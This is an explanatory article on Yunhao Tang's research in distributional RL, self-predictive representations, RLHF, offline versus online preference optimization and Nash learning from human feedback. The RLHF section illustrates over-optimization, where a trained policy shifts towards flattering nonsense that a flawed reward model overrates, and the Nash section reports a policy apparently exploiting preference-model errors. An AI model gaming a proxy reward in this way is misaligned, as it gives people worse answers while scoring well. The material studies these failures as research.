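# Yunhao Tang's work on preference optimization and scalable oversight at Google DeepMind

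## Yunhao Tang's career and the training methods he worked on

Yunhao (Robin) Tang is a reinforcement learning researcher who spent a few years at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. Tang's early papers are mostly about the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning. Many of his later papers apply it to language models, which can learn from people's comparisons of their answers. He led the papers on Generalized Preference Optimization, a family of methods for learning from a fixed set of comparisons, and on the gap between training on a fixed set and training on fresh answers. He was one of many co-authors of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which treats learning from comparisons as a two-player game, and of a large test of debate as a way for weak judges to supervise strong models.

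Tang studied physics before a PhD on reinforcement learning at Columbia University. During the doctorate he did two internships at DeepMind Paris with Rémi Munos, a reinforcement learning theorist who went on to co-author many of his papers. Tang has briefly described his work since then. He worked at DeepMind in London and Paris, again with Munos, and was a core contributor to the post-training of Google's language models Gemini 1 to 1.5, focusing on tool use and agents. (Post-training is what a developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text.) At Meta he led the prototype and the algorithmic recipes for online reinforcement learning in the Llama research group, and was part of a small team that scaled the training up for Llama 3.3 to 4. He then worked on reasoning at the French company Mistral. He is listed on the pre-training team at Anthropic on a June 2026 copy of his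 homepage, and no later record of a move was found.

Tang's later work includes two papers from 2025. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system that generates answers and updates the model at the same time, with a 10.7-fold gain in training throughput on a model of 405 billion parameters. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEPO, a method that extends reinforcement learning to questions whose answers no program can check, such as long proofs, by favouring reasoning that makes a known good answer more probable.

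The public record on Tang is technical. ML Anthology's index page *Tang, Yunhao* lists 49 publications. Searches found one talk, on representation learning, which AIDRC (2023) announced as part of a seminar series at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. They found no post, interview or talk with his views on AI risk or governance. His name on a paper about supervising stronger AI systems shows that he worked on the problem, but it is little evidence of how dangerous he thinks such systems are.

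### Predicting the whole spread of returns

An agent's return is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, for a discount factor γ below 1. Classical reinforcement learning predicts the average return from each state, while distributional reinforcement learning predicts the full probability distribution of the return. The distribution lets an agent account for risk. For example, a ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has the same average as a certain payment of 1, but a cautious agent should treat them very differently. The distribution also gives a learning system more to learn from than a single number does, which researchers suspect is why deep learning agents do well with it.

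A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so quantile temporal-difference learning stores m numbers for each state x. The i-th number, θ(x,i), should settle at the value below which a share qᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m) of the returns fall. With m = 10 these shares are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. After a step from state x to state x′ with reward r, the algorithm does not wait to see how the future turns out. It uses its own estimates for x′ as stand-ins:

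θ(x,i) ← θ(x,i) + (α/m) · Σⱼ ( qᵢ − 1[ r + γθ(x′,j) < θ(x,i) ] )

Here α is the step size, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Each sampled return raises the estimate by αqᵢ if the sample is at or above it, and lowers it by α(1 − qᵢ) if the sample is below. These changes cancel out on average when a fraction qᵢ of samples falls below the estimate.

In the ticket example, with m = 10, nine estimates go to 0 and the top one goes to 10, which reproduces the true distribution. With m = 4, the top level is 87.5%, below the 90% mark where the prize begins, so all four estimates go to 0 and the prediction omits the prize. With m = 5, the top level is exactly 90%. Anywhere between 0 and 10, the top estimate rises by 0.9α one time in ten and falls by 0.1α nine times in ten. These changes cancel on average, so every value in that range is an equilibrium.

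That multiplicity is one reason the algorithm was hard to analyze for years, even as engineers used it to steer stratospheric balloons and to search for new algorithms. Another is that each update depends only on whether a sample falls above or below the estimate, not on how far away it is. The usual proof for temporal-difference learning requires each update to move the estimates, on average, closer to the truth by a fixed factor, which these updates do not do. In *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023), Rowland, Munos and colleagues, with Tang as fourth of nine authors, proved convergence another way. They compared the algorithm with a continuous path that can move in any of a set of directions at each moment (a differential inclusion), which handles the sudden jumps in the update, and constructed a quantity that shows where such paths end up. The estimates converge,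 with probability 1, to the resting points of the corresponding procedure that uses exact probabilities instead of samples.

The proof needs weaker assumptions than the classical one because each update has a bounded size, so a rare reward of a million moves an estimate no further than a reward of ten would. However, the algorithm converges to its own fixed points, which can differ from the true distribution, as in the m = 4 ticket example. Rowland and colleagues bound that difference separately.

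How fast the estimates converge was unknown until *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a rate for the version that keeps a table of states and updates all of them in every round. With well-chosen step sizes, the error after T rounds shrinks roughly as √(m/T), where m is the number of quantiles. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds, and doubling the number of quantiles takes about twice as many for the same accuracy. The method can also be useful when only the average matters, because quantile learning can beat ordinary temporal-difference learning at predicting the mean, as Tang notes in *Selected Publications*. Another of Tang's papers with Rowland covers this subject.

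### Self-predictive learning

An agent that uses a camera needs a compact summary of its situation, called a representation. Self-predictive learning produces one without rewards or labels. It assigns each state x a vector φ(x) of k numbers and trains these vectors together with a predictor W to reduce the average of ‖Wφ(x) − φ(y)‖² over observed steps from a state x to the next state y.

An algorithm of this type could reach zero prediction error by giving every state the same vector, which would make the representation useless. Yet such algorithms worked well in practice. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022), presented at ICML in 2023, explains why they need not collapse in this way.

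In their explanation, the predictor learns faster than the representation, so W is always the best predictor for the current φ. The update also treats the target φ(y) as fixed and adjusts the representation only through the prediction side. If the vectors φ(x) are the rows of a table Φ, each column is one feature across all states. As in any least-squares regression, the best linear predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the current features. The update to the features is a combination of those errors, so it is at right angles to every existing column. The columns therefore rotate together, and their lengths and the angles between them stay the same, which means ΦᵀΦ is constant. Columns that start out pointing in different directions cannot become parallel, as they would if the representation gave all states the same vector.

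Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly generated environments with two features each. The columns stayed close to perpendicular when both conditions held, but began to align when the researchers let the update also flow through the target or added noise to the predictor. Real systems never have an exactly optimal predictor, so the theorem explains a tendency in them but does not guarantee it.

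A representation can avoid collapse without being informative, so to explain what makes one informative, the paper uses the transition matrix T, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another. An eigenvector of T is a pattern of values over the states that one step, on average, multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. For example, suppose states A1 and A2 are in one room and B1 and B2 are in another. At each step the agent goes to either state of its current room with probability 0.45 each and to either state of the other room with probability 0.05 each. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1, and the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which distinguishes the rooms, has eigenvalue 0.8. Patterns that distinguish only states within a room have eigenvalue 0, since one step erases the difference. The two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore capture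 only which room the agent is in, which is a sensible summary for predicting where it will be next.

Tang and colleagues proved that self-predictive learning moves towards such summaries. Under their assumptions, the sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀTΦ never decreases during training, and it is largest when the features span the k eigenvectors of T with the largest absolute eigenvalues. The gradient steps thus perform a spectral decomposition of the dynamics without representing T explicitly.

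The theorem relies on strong assumptions. All states must be equally common, the features must start perpendicular and of unit length, and T must be symmetric, meaning that a step from x to y is as likely as one from y to x. Even then, training can stop at a lower local maximum. In the paper's example with two states, the agent switches state with probability 0.9, and a single feature has two candidate directions, (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) with eigenvalue −0.8. The quantity that training increases is 1 at the first and 0.64 at the second, and a run that starts close enough to (1, −1) stays there. (The paper describes such a run as ending at one of four other equilibrium points, but the quantity is 0 at all four, and the theorem rules out a decrease.) The example also shows a limit of the non-collapse result. That result preserves the angles between feature columns, so with only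 one column it does not prevent training from ending at the higher maximum, where the feature is constant.

When T is not symmetric, the increase can become a decrease. The proposed remedy is a bidirectional version, which learns a second representation by predicting backwards in time and has more general guarantees.

The theory also averaged over the agent's actions, while practical systems predict the next state given the action. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by giving each action its own predictor. Tang was fourth of ten authors on the paper, which was published at the AISTATS conference in 2025. Suppose there are two states and two actions, where "stay" keeps the state 95% of the time and "switch" changes it 95% of the time. If the agent picks actions at random, both next states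 are equally likely wherever it starts, so the averaged dynamics don't distinguish the states. But the pattern that distinguishes them has eigenvalue 0.9 under "stay" and −0.9 under "switch". The original objective ranks patterns by the square of the average eigenvalue, which is 0 here, while the action-conditional one uses the average of the squares, which is 0.81. The difference is the variance across actions, so the newer objective gives extra weight to features that reveal what an action does.

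This ranking holds exactly only under further assumptions, including that all actions share the same eigenvectors. The experiments were not limited to cases that meet these assumptions. In small linear problems, the two representations estimated state values about equally well, and the action-conditional one was better at estimating the advantage of one action over another. It also did better overall with two deep learning agents on grid worlds and classic control tasks. A third objective, which kept only the variance term, fitted advantages best but worked poorly for agents because it discarded features that state values depend on.

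### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The reward is hard to define for language models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, though most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) emerged mainly as a way to handle hard-to-specify problems like this one, according to the RLHF Book, an online textbook.

It starts from a language model that can already follow a prompt, the reference policy π_ref. A policy, here, is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each single response a score r(x,y). The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference of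 two scores:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

In the last step the developers train a policy π to score well without straying too far. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, puts it, this step maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

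average of r(x,y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from the trained policy. It is zero when the trained and reference policies agree and grows as they differ more. The regularization strength τ sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

This problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that for each prompt the objective equals τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Only the second term depends on π, and it is best at zero, when π equals π_opt. Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, since it sums over every possible response, so in practice training approaches the solution by gradient steps. But the formula makes plain what training aims at: it takes the reference model's habits and multiplies each response's probability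 by an exponential of its score.

The exponential is also where the trouble starts, because the scores contain errors. Take an invented case with three possible responses. A is mediocre, B is good, and C is a rare piece of flattering nonsense that the reward model overrates. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1, while their scores are 0, 1 and 3. The formula then gives these results:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality |
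|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| τ = 1 | 75.5% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| τ = 0.5 | 44.0% | 36.2% | 19.8% | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| τ = 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.2% | 6.55 | 2.92 | −0.93 |

As τ falls, the average score keeps rising, even after true quality starts to fall. True quality improves at first, peaks, and then drops well below where it began. This is called over-optimization, where training past some point on a stand-in for human judgement makes the answers worse. A strong penalty avoids the collapse but gives up some improvement, and the best setting depends on errors that nobody can see in advance.

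In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) call RLHF the canonical framework for aligning language models. They compared training on fresh responses with training on a fixed set in the setting of over-optimization.

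## Training on fixed comparisons, and why fresh samples do better

Offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, takes less computation than the full RLHF procedure because it needs no separate reward model and the language model doesn't have to generate responses during training. Researchers proposed several such methods in 2023, each with its own formula. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that three of the best known belong to one family, which they called GPO.

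### A family of losses

The derivation treats reward learning as a classification problem. Given a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, a reward model classifies the pair correctly when r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) is positive. The count of mistakes is flat almost everywhere, so gradient steps cannot reduce it. The usual remedy is to minimize the average of f(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero.

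The reward model then drops out. Rearranging the exact solution of the RLHF problem gives r(x,y) = τ log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x). The unknown Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is τρ, where ρ is the margin:

ρ = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

The margin measures how much more the trained policy favours the winner over the loser than the reference policy does. The GPO loss is the average of f(τρ) over the dataset, and training adjusts the policy to minimize this loss directly.

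A logistic f gives direct preference optimization (DPO), a hinge gives the comparison part of sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), and a square gives identity preference optimization (IPO). To see how they differ, suppose τ = 1 and both responses start with probability 0.2. If training raises the winner's probability to 0.4 and lowers the loser's to 0.1, then ρ = log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.386.

| Method | f(τρ) | Loss at ρ = 0 | Loss at ρ = 1.386 | Slope at ρ = 1.386 |
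|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−τρ)) | 0.693 | 0.223 | −0.20 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − τρ) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | (τρ − 1)² | 1 | 0.149 | +0.77 |

DPO still pushes the margin up, though less strongly than at the start. SLiC has stopped, and IPO pulls the margin back towards 1. (IPO's target margin is more often written as 1/(2τ). The GPO version has a target of 1/τ, which only changes the scale of τ.)

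The difference matters most when one response always wins. If raters prefer y_w four times out of five, the DPO loss is lowest at τρ = log 4 (about 1.386), and training pushes ρ no further. If they prefer it every time, the loss has no minimum and the policy drifts towards certainty. Tang and colleagues reproduced this in a toy problem with three actions, always ranked in the same order. At τ = 1, the logistic loss led to a policy that always took the top action, while the hinge and squared losses kept the policy closer to its uniform starting point. Real preferences are rarely so consistent, and DPO behaves reasonably well in practice.

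Near the reference policy the smooth losses look alike. When τρ is small,

f(τρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)τρ + ½f″(0)τ²ρ²

Since f′(0) is negative, the middle term rewards a larger margin. The last term penalizes the squared margin, which keeps the policy near the reference. The strength of the penalty relative to the reward depends on τ times the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss. DPO therefore needs about twice the τ of IPO, in the GPO scaling, for the same restraint. This comparison holds only for small margins. An exponential loss, one of three new variants in the paper, also has a ratio of 1, but it keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes the margin up. The hinge loss is a straight line near zero and restrains the policy only by going flat at τρ = 1.

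### A penalty on the dataset's responses

RLHF penalizes KL divergence, while the offline losses penalize ρ² on pairs from the dataset. Tang and colleagues showed that the gradient of the KL divergence is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of ρ² averaged over pairs that the current policy generates rather than pairs from the dataset.

The offline penalty and the KL divergence can differ greatly. In an invented example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The dataset compares only A with B. If training halves the probabilities of A and B and moves the rest to C, the policy becomes 0.25, 0.2 and 0.55. The margin between A and B is still 0, so the offline penalty is 0, but the KL divergence has risen to 0.63.

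In a summarization task, the two penalties moved together when τ was large, but not when τ was small and the policy was far from the reference. Tang and colleagues also compared six losses on this task. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human raters, used it to relabel the dataset, and measured how often each trained policy beat a strong fixed opponent. For every loss, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The curves nearly coincided, peaking at similar win rates and similar distances from the reference policy.

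The best τ was about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated variant, and around 10 for most of the others, a wider gap than the expansion near zero would suggest. In a separate test on the original human labels, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge, all six losses did best with τ between 0.1 and 1 and performed about equally well. So in practice, choosing τ well matters more than choosing among these losses.

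GPO needs pairs, but users more often leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) adapted the approach to single scored responses in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*; Tang was one of four equal contributors. Without a second response, Z(x) does not cancel, so their method, direct reward optimization (DRO), trains a second network V(x) to estimate τ log Z(x). It minimizes the average of ½(r(x,y) − V(x) − τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))². With PaLM 2 as judge, DRO's responses beat those of KTO, an earlier method for single responses, 63.4% of the time with 770-million-parameter models and 57.5% with 3-billion-parameter ones. The comparison covered only one dataset and somewhat favoured DRO, which trained on the full scores while KTO received only whether each score was above the batch average.

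### Comparing offline and online training

Online training keeps sampling new responses from the current policy. Its advantage over offline training is well known in other areas of reinforcement learning, where new actions receive real rewards. In RLHF the advantage is less obvious, because online training adds no new human judgement. The model that scores the new responses was trained on the same comparisons that offline training uses.

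In their 2024 study of the performance gap, Tang and colleagues tested whether online training still outperforms offline training. Tang initiated the project, ran experiments and wrote the draft. The team used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's two sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Chat Arena, where people compare chatbots side by side. For each dataset, an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabelled the data in place of human raters.

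In the offline arm, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, a preference model of the same size first learned from those pairs, then judged pairs of responses that the policy generated during training. Both arms started from the same fine-tuned model and used the IPO loss with a target margin of 1/(2τ). In the paper's main formula, the target instead grows with the regularization strength, which contradicts the paper's text and appendix. The golden model scored each policy by comparing its responses with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

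At equal KL divergence, online training generally gave higher win rates, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest on summarization and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning does not explain the gap. They then tested five possible explanations.

Online training might do better because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on them in their original order would reproduce the online run almost exactly. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where the policy came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to match the current policy perfectly. But a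 policy seems to learn less from responses it would have given at another stage of training.

**Data quality.** Offline training might do worse because the fixed datasets contain mediocre responses. To test this, the researchers generated both responses in every pair with the much stronger final online policy and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the starting policy. Standard theory predicts that the trained policy will outperform the one that generated the data, but it assumes that the data cover every possible response, and a strong policy's samples cover only a small part of them.

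**Classification accuracy.** A policy can also act as a classifier by predicting that the response with the larger log(π/π_ref) will win. Offline policies reached about 70% accuracy at best, while the separate preference models reached 70–90%. This lower accuracy probably doesn't explain why offline policies did worse than online ones, because accuracy and win rate had little correlation among offline policies. Online policies also wrote better responses even though they classified the fixed pairs no better than chance.

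Offline training also made the winning responses in the dataset less likely. It widened the margin by lowering the probability of the losing responses even more, and the lost probability went to responses outside the dataset, as in the invented example above. The winning responses also became less likely in online training, but the decline was much smaller.

IPO uses a contrastive loss, which compares two responses, and this might cause the gap between online and offline training. To test this, the researchers replaced it with fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. Offline training still did worse, except on Chat Arena, where it did about as well as online training and slightly better at high KL divergence. This time, training on shuffled online data closely matched the online results. The order of the data therefore seems to matter much more for a contrastive loss, while coverage explains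 more of the gap when the policy only imitates winners.

**Model size.** Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, slowly narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not remove it either. On two of the three tasks in this test, shuffled online data came considerably closer to online training as the policies grew. The results on Chat Arena were again less clear, as online and offline training performed similarly at 3 billion parameters. These experiments don't show whether much larger models would close the gap.

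A final experiment varied the source of the offline pairs. Pairs worked best when at least one response came from the starting policy or a similar one. Pairing responses from early and late in online training, which differ more in quality, did not help by itself. The original datasets were hard to improve on, probably because the starting policy had been fine-tuned on their responses and so produced similar ones. A developer who regularly collects new responses from the current model can therefore get much of the benefit of online training, even with an offline method.

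The study used no state-of-the-art models and measured performance only on training prompts. It compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence, which does not account for the extra computation that online training needs. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that different datasets and stronger models could change the result.

### Fresh responses or a better judge?

Unlike the offline arm, the online arm had fresh responses and a separate preference model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the preference model accounts for a substantial part of the gap. They trained a preference model and a DPO policy on the same data, starting from the same language model. The preference model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the policy and was better at picking the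 best and worst of several new responses.

Their method, DP3O, brings this advantage to offline training. It keeps the original pairs but adds the preference model's probabilities as training targets, so the policy learns that one response is, say, 60% likely to win instead of only that it won. The experiments used dialogue data and policies with 2.8 billion parameters. They included iterative DPO, a partly online method that generated new responses in three rounds.

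| Method | Average win rate | With 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped | Training hours, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed about half of the gap without generating any new responses. The remaining 4.7 points suggest that fresh responses also help, although Zhang and colleagues call DP3O comparable to iterative DPO. Fresh responses help only when the preference model judging them is good enough. With 45% of the labels flipped, that model learned little about the real preferences, and each round of new responses made the policy worse at satisfying them.

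Zhang and colleagues also write that the 2024 study overlooked the quality of the reward model. This criticism is only partly fair, because the study measured the preference models' accuracy and found that it was higher than the policies'. Its experiments also show that better labels are not enough. Outside Chat Arena, offline IPO did poorly both on the shuffled data, which the preference model had labelled, and on responses from the final online policy, which the golden model had labelled. But those labels recorded only which response won, so the study did not test whether probabilities would have helped.

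Both causes probably matter. A separate preference model learns more from the comparisons, and using it to evaluate fresh responses helps correct the mistakes the policy currently makes.

### Putting the right penalty on old and new data

In two papers led at Meta in 2025, Tang returned to the KL penalty, which is meant to keep a policy near its reference. Tang and Munos (2025) found in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that common code for this penalty computes the wrong gradient. Programmers often estimate the divergence as the average of log(π/π_ref) over sampled responses and let software differentiate the estimate. This calculation ignores that changing the policy also changes which responses it samples. The remaining gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy near its reference.

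A popular alternative reduces the estimate's noise by adding π_ref/π − 1. Differentiating this version gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. Half the squared log ratio is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct when the samples come from the current policy. This last result is the single-response version of the identity in the GPO paper.

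The error matters little while the policies are close. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, the swapped penalty worked about as well as the correct one. When they trained a model of that size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it did not initially resemble, the swapped penalty did little to reduce the divergence, while the correct one reduced it steadily.

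*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes AGRO for training on data from another policy. For the optimal policy, r(x,y) − τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) has the same value, τ log Z(x), for every response to a prompt. AGRO therefore trains the policy to make this quantity vary as little as possible between responses, whatever their source. This is the DRO loss when there is one response per prompt and a learned V(x), and it resembles IPO when there are two responses, with the difference in rewards replacing the preference label.

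In a small test on data from the reference policy, AGRO reached the optimal policy, while standard policy-gradient training with a KL penalty did not. So although the squared penalty is a poor substitute for KL divergence on old data, it leads to the right optimum as long as the data cover every response the reference policy can give, which real datasets never do.

Tang and colleagues tested AGRO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. With fresh samples, a version of AGRO that also accounts for changes in what the policy samples improved test performance by 7%, compared with 4% for standard training. In another experiment, they replaced about half of the fresh samples with older ones. Learning slowed, but the model earned the same reward at a given KL divergence, which fits the earlier finding that light shuffling is harmless.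 Training entirely on the reference policy's responses was more fragile. AGRO did better than the KL-penalized method in this setting, but without any penalty, performance collapsed after repeated passes through the data. This did not happen with fresh samples. Even AGRO can become unstable when the data come from a policy very different from the current one.

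## Preference learning as a two-player game

A reward model's scores put all the responses to a prompt in one order, but a group's preferences may have no such order. One majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, even if every person in the group is consistent. To address this, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which takes two responses and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Tang is one of nine equal contributors among the paper's 18 authors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits the basic idea to earlier work by Wang and colleagues and places *Nash Learning* among the first papers to study it with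 a KL penalty.

### Where a single score fails

The paper illustrates the problem with three responses and three types of people. Each type has one firm preference and otherwise chooses at random. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each. With ε = 0.06, the population looks like this:

| Type | Share of people | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3% | Response 2 over response 1 |
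| 2 | 36.3% | Response 1 over response 3 |
| 3 | 36.3% | Response 3 over response 2 |

In the whole population, response 2 beats response 1 in 63.7% of comparisons, response 1 beats response 3 in 68.2%, and response 3 beats response 2 in 68.2%. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained equally on all three pairs gives responses 1, 2 and 3 scores of about 0.06, −0.06 and 0. Without a KL penalty, RLHF then always picks response 1, although most people prefer response 2 to response 1. If ε is slightly negative, RLHF always picks response 2 instead.

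The Nash equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε, or about 0.363, 0.363 and 0.273. Every response wins exactly half of its comparisons with this mixture, so no policy can beat it. The probabilities shift smoothly as ε passes through zero. The contrast with RLHF is weaker in practice, because a KL penalty makes RLHF's probabilities shift smoothly too. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.05, RLHF would give the three responses probabilities of 0.718, 0.065 and 0.216.

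Even when the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences perfectly, the policy with the highest average score can lose to another policy more often than it wins. In another of the paper's examples, three responses have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must pick response 1 twice as often as response 2. The highest average score, 0.73, comes from picking response 1 two-thirds of the time and response 2 one-third. Always picking response 3 scores 0.69, but people prefer it to that mixture 50.5% of the time.

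Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which responses the developers collected. A reward model's score reflects how a response fared against the others in the data, so it can change when the data change. The probability that people prefer one response to another does not depend on which responses were collected, although a model trained on limited data will still estimate it better for responses similar to those it was trained on.

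### The game and Nash-MD

Let P(π ≻ π′) be the average probability that a response from policy π beats one from policy π′. One player chooses π to maximize this probability, and the other chooses π′ to minimize it. In the regularized version, each player also pays for moving away from the reference policy:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

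π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

The formula resembles the exact solution of the RLHF problem, with the score replaced by the probability of beating the policy itself. Because π appears on both sides, it can't be computed directly, and an algorithm has to approach it step by step.

The paper's algorithm is Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that update a policy by multiplying its probabilities. Each step first mixes the current policy π_t with the reference policy:

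π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

Here η is the step size. The algorithm then works out how often each response beats the mixture, and reweights the mixture in favour of the responses that do well:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix))

For example, suppose that a policy in the three-response example picks response 1 80% of the time. With a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and τ = 0.25, one step gives these results:

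| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mixture | 0.704 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Probability of beating the mixture | 0.507 | 0.569 | 0.399 |
| New policy | 0.708 | 0.158 | 0.134 |

Mixing pulls the policy towards the reference, and the reweighting then helps response 2 most because it beats the overused response 1.

Munos and colleagues proved that with step sizes of 2/(τ(t+2)), the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. It also applies to the last policy, whereas many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and the current policy may keep circling the equilibrium. Using that average would mean storing many copies of a large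 model and sampling from them.

A language model cannot list every response, so the practical version, Nash-MD-PG, uses policy gradients. For each prompt, the current policy generates a response y, and a mixed opponent, proportional to π^(1−β) · π_ref^β, generates a response y′. The update then follows

∇log π(y|x) · ( P(y ≻ y′|x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) )

The mixture weight β is now a separate setting. At β = 0 the policy plays against itself, and at β = 1 it learns to beat the fixed reference policy. Sampling exactly from the mixture would require summing over all possible responses, so the researchers mix the two models' predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This gives a somewhat different opponent, and they left studying the effect of that difference to future work.

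The convergence proof therefore does not cover the version used on language models. Even if it did, it would guarantee little, because at the τ = 0.008 used in the experiments, the bound falls to 1 only after about 125,000 steps, and the researchers trained for 10,000.

### The first summarization test

The team tested the method on summarization with a policy of 770 million parameters. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On test data, the preference model agreed with human raters about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%. The team then used PaLM 2 to compare 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of trained policies, which gives a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points.

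| Mixture weight β | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

Nash-MD with β = 0.125 did best, and it also beat self-play in 59.2% of PaLM 2's comparisons. The dip at β = 0.25 is larger than the sampling error, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

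The policy trained against the fixed reference beat that reference 94.3% of the time, less often than RLHF did (99.0%), and it lost to every other trained policy. Munos and colleagues suspect it learned to exploit errors in the preference model. They also tried Nash-EMA, whose opponent uses a running average of the policy's past parameters. Its four variants won between 32% and 51% of comparisons with RLHF.

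The researchers present the experiment as a demonstration that the approach works on a language model, and they write that it does not aim to show that one method is superior. RLHF and the game-based methods used different learned models, and the team did little tuning.

### Online IPO as self-play

Tang was also fifth of 13 authors on *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024), which found a close connection between IPO, an offline method, and games. The paper showed that when IPO is run online, with the current policy generating both responses and a preference model labelling them, it has the same expected gradient as self-play, up to a constant factor.

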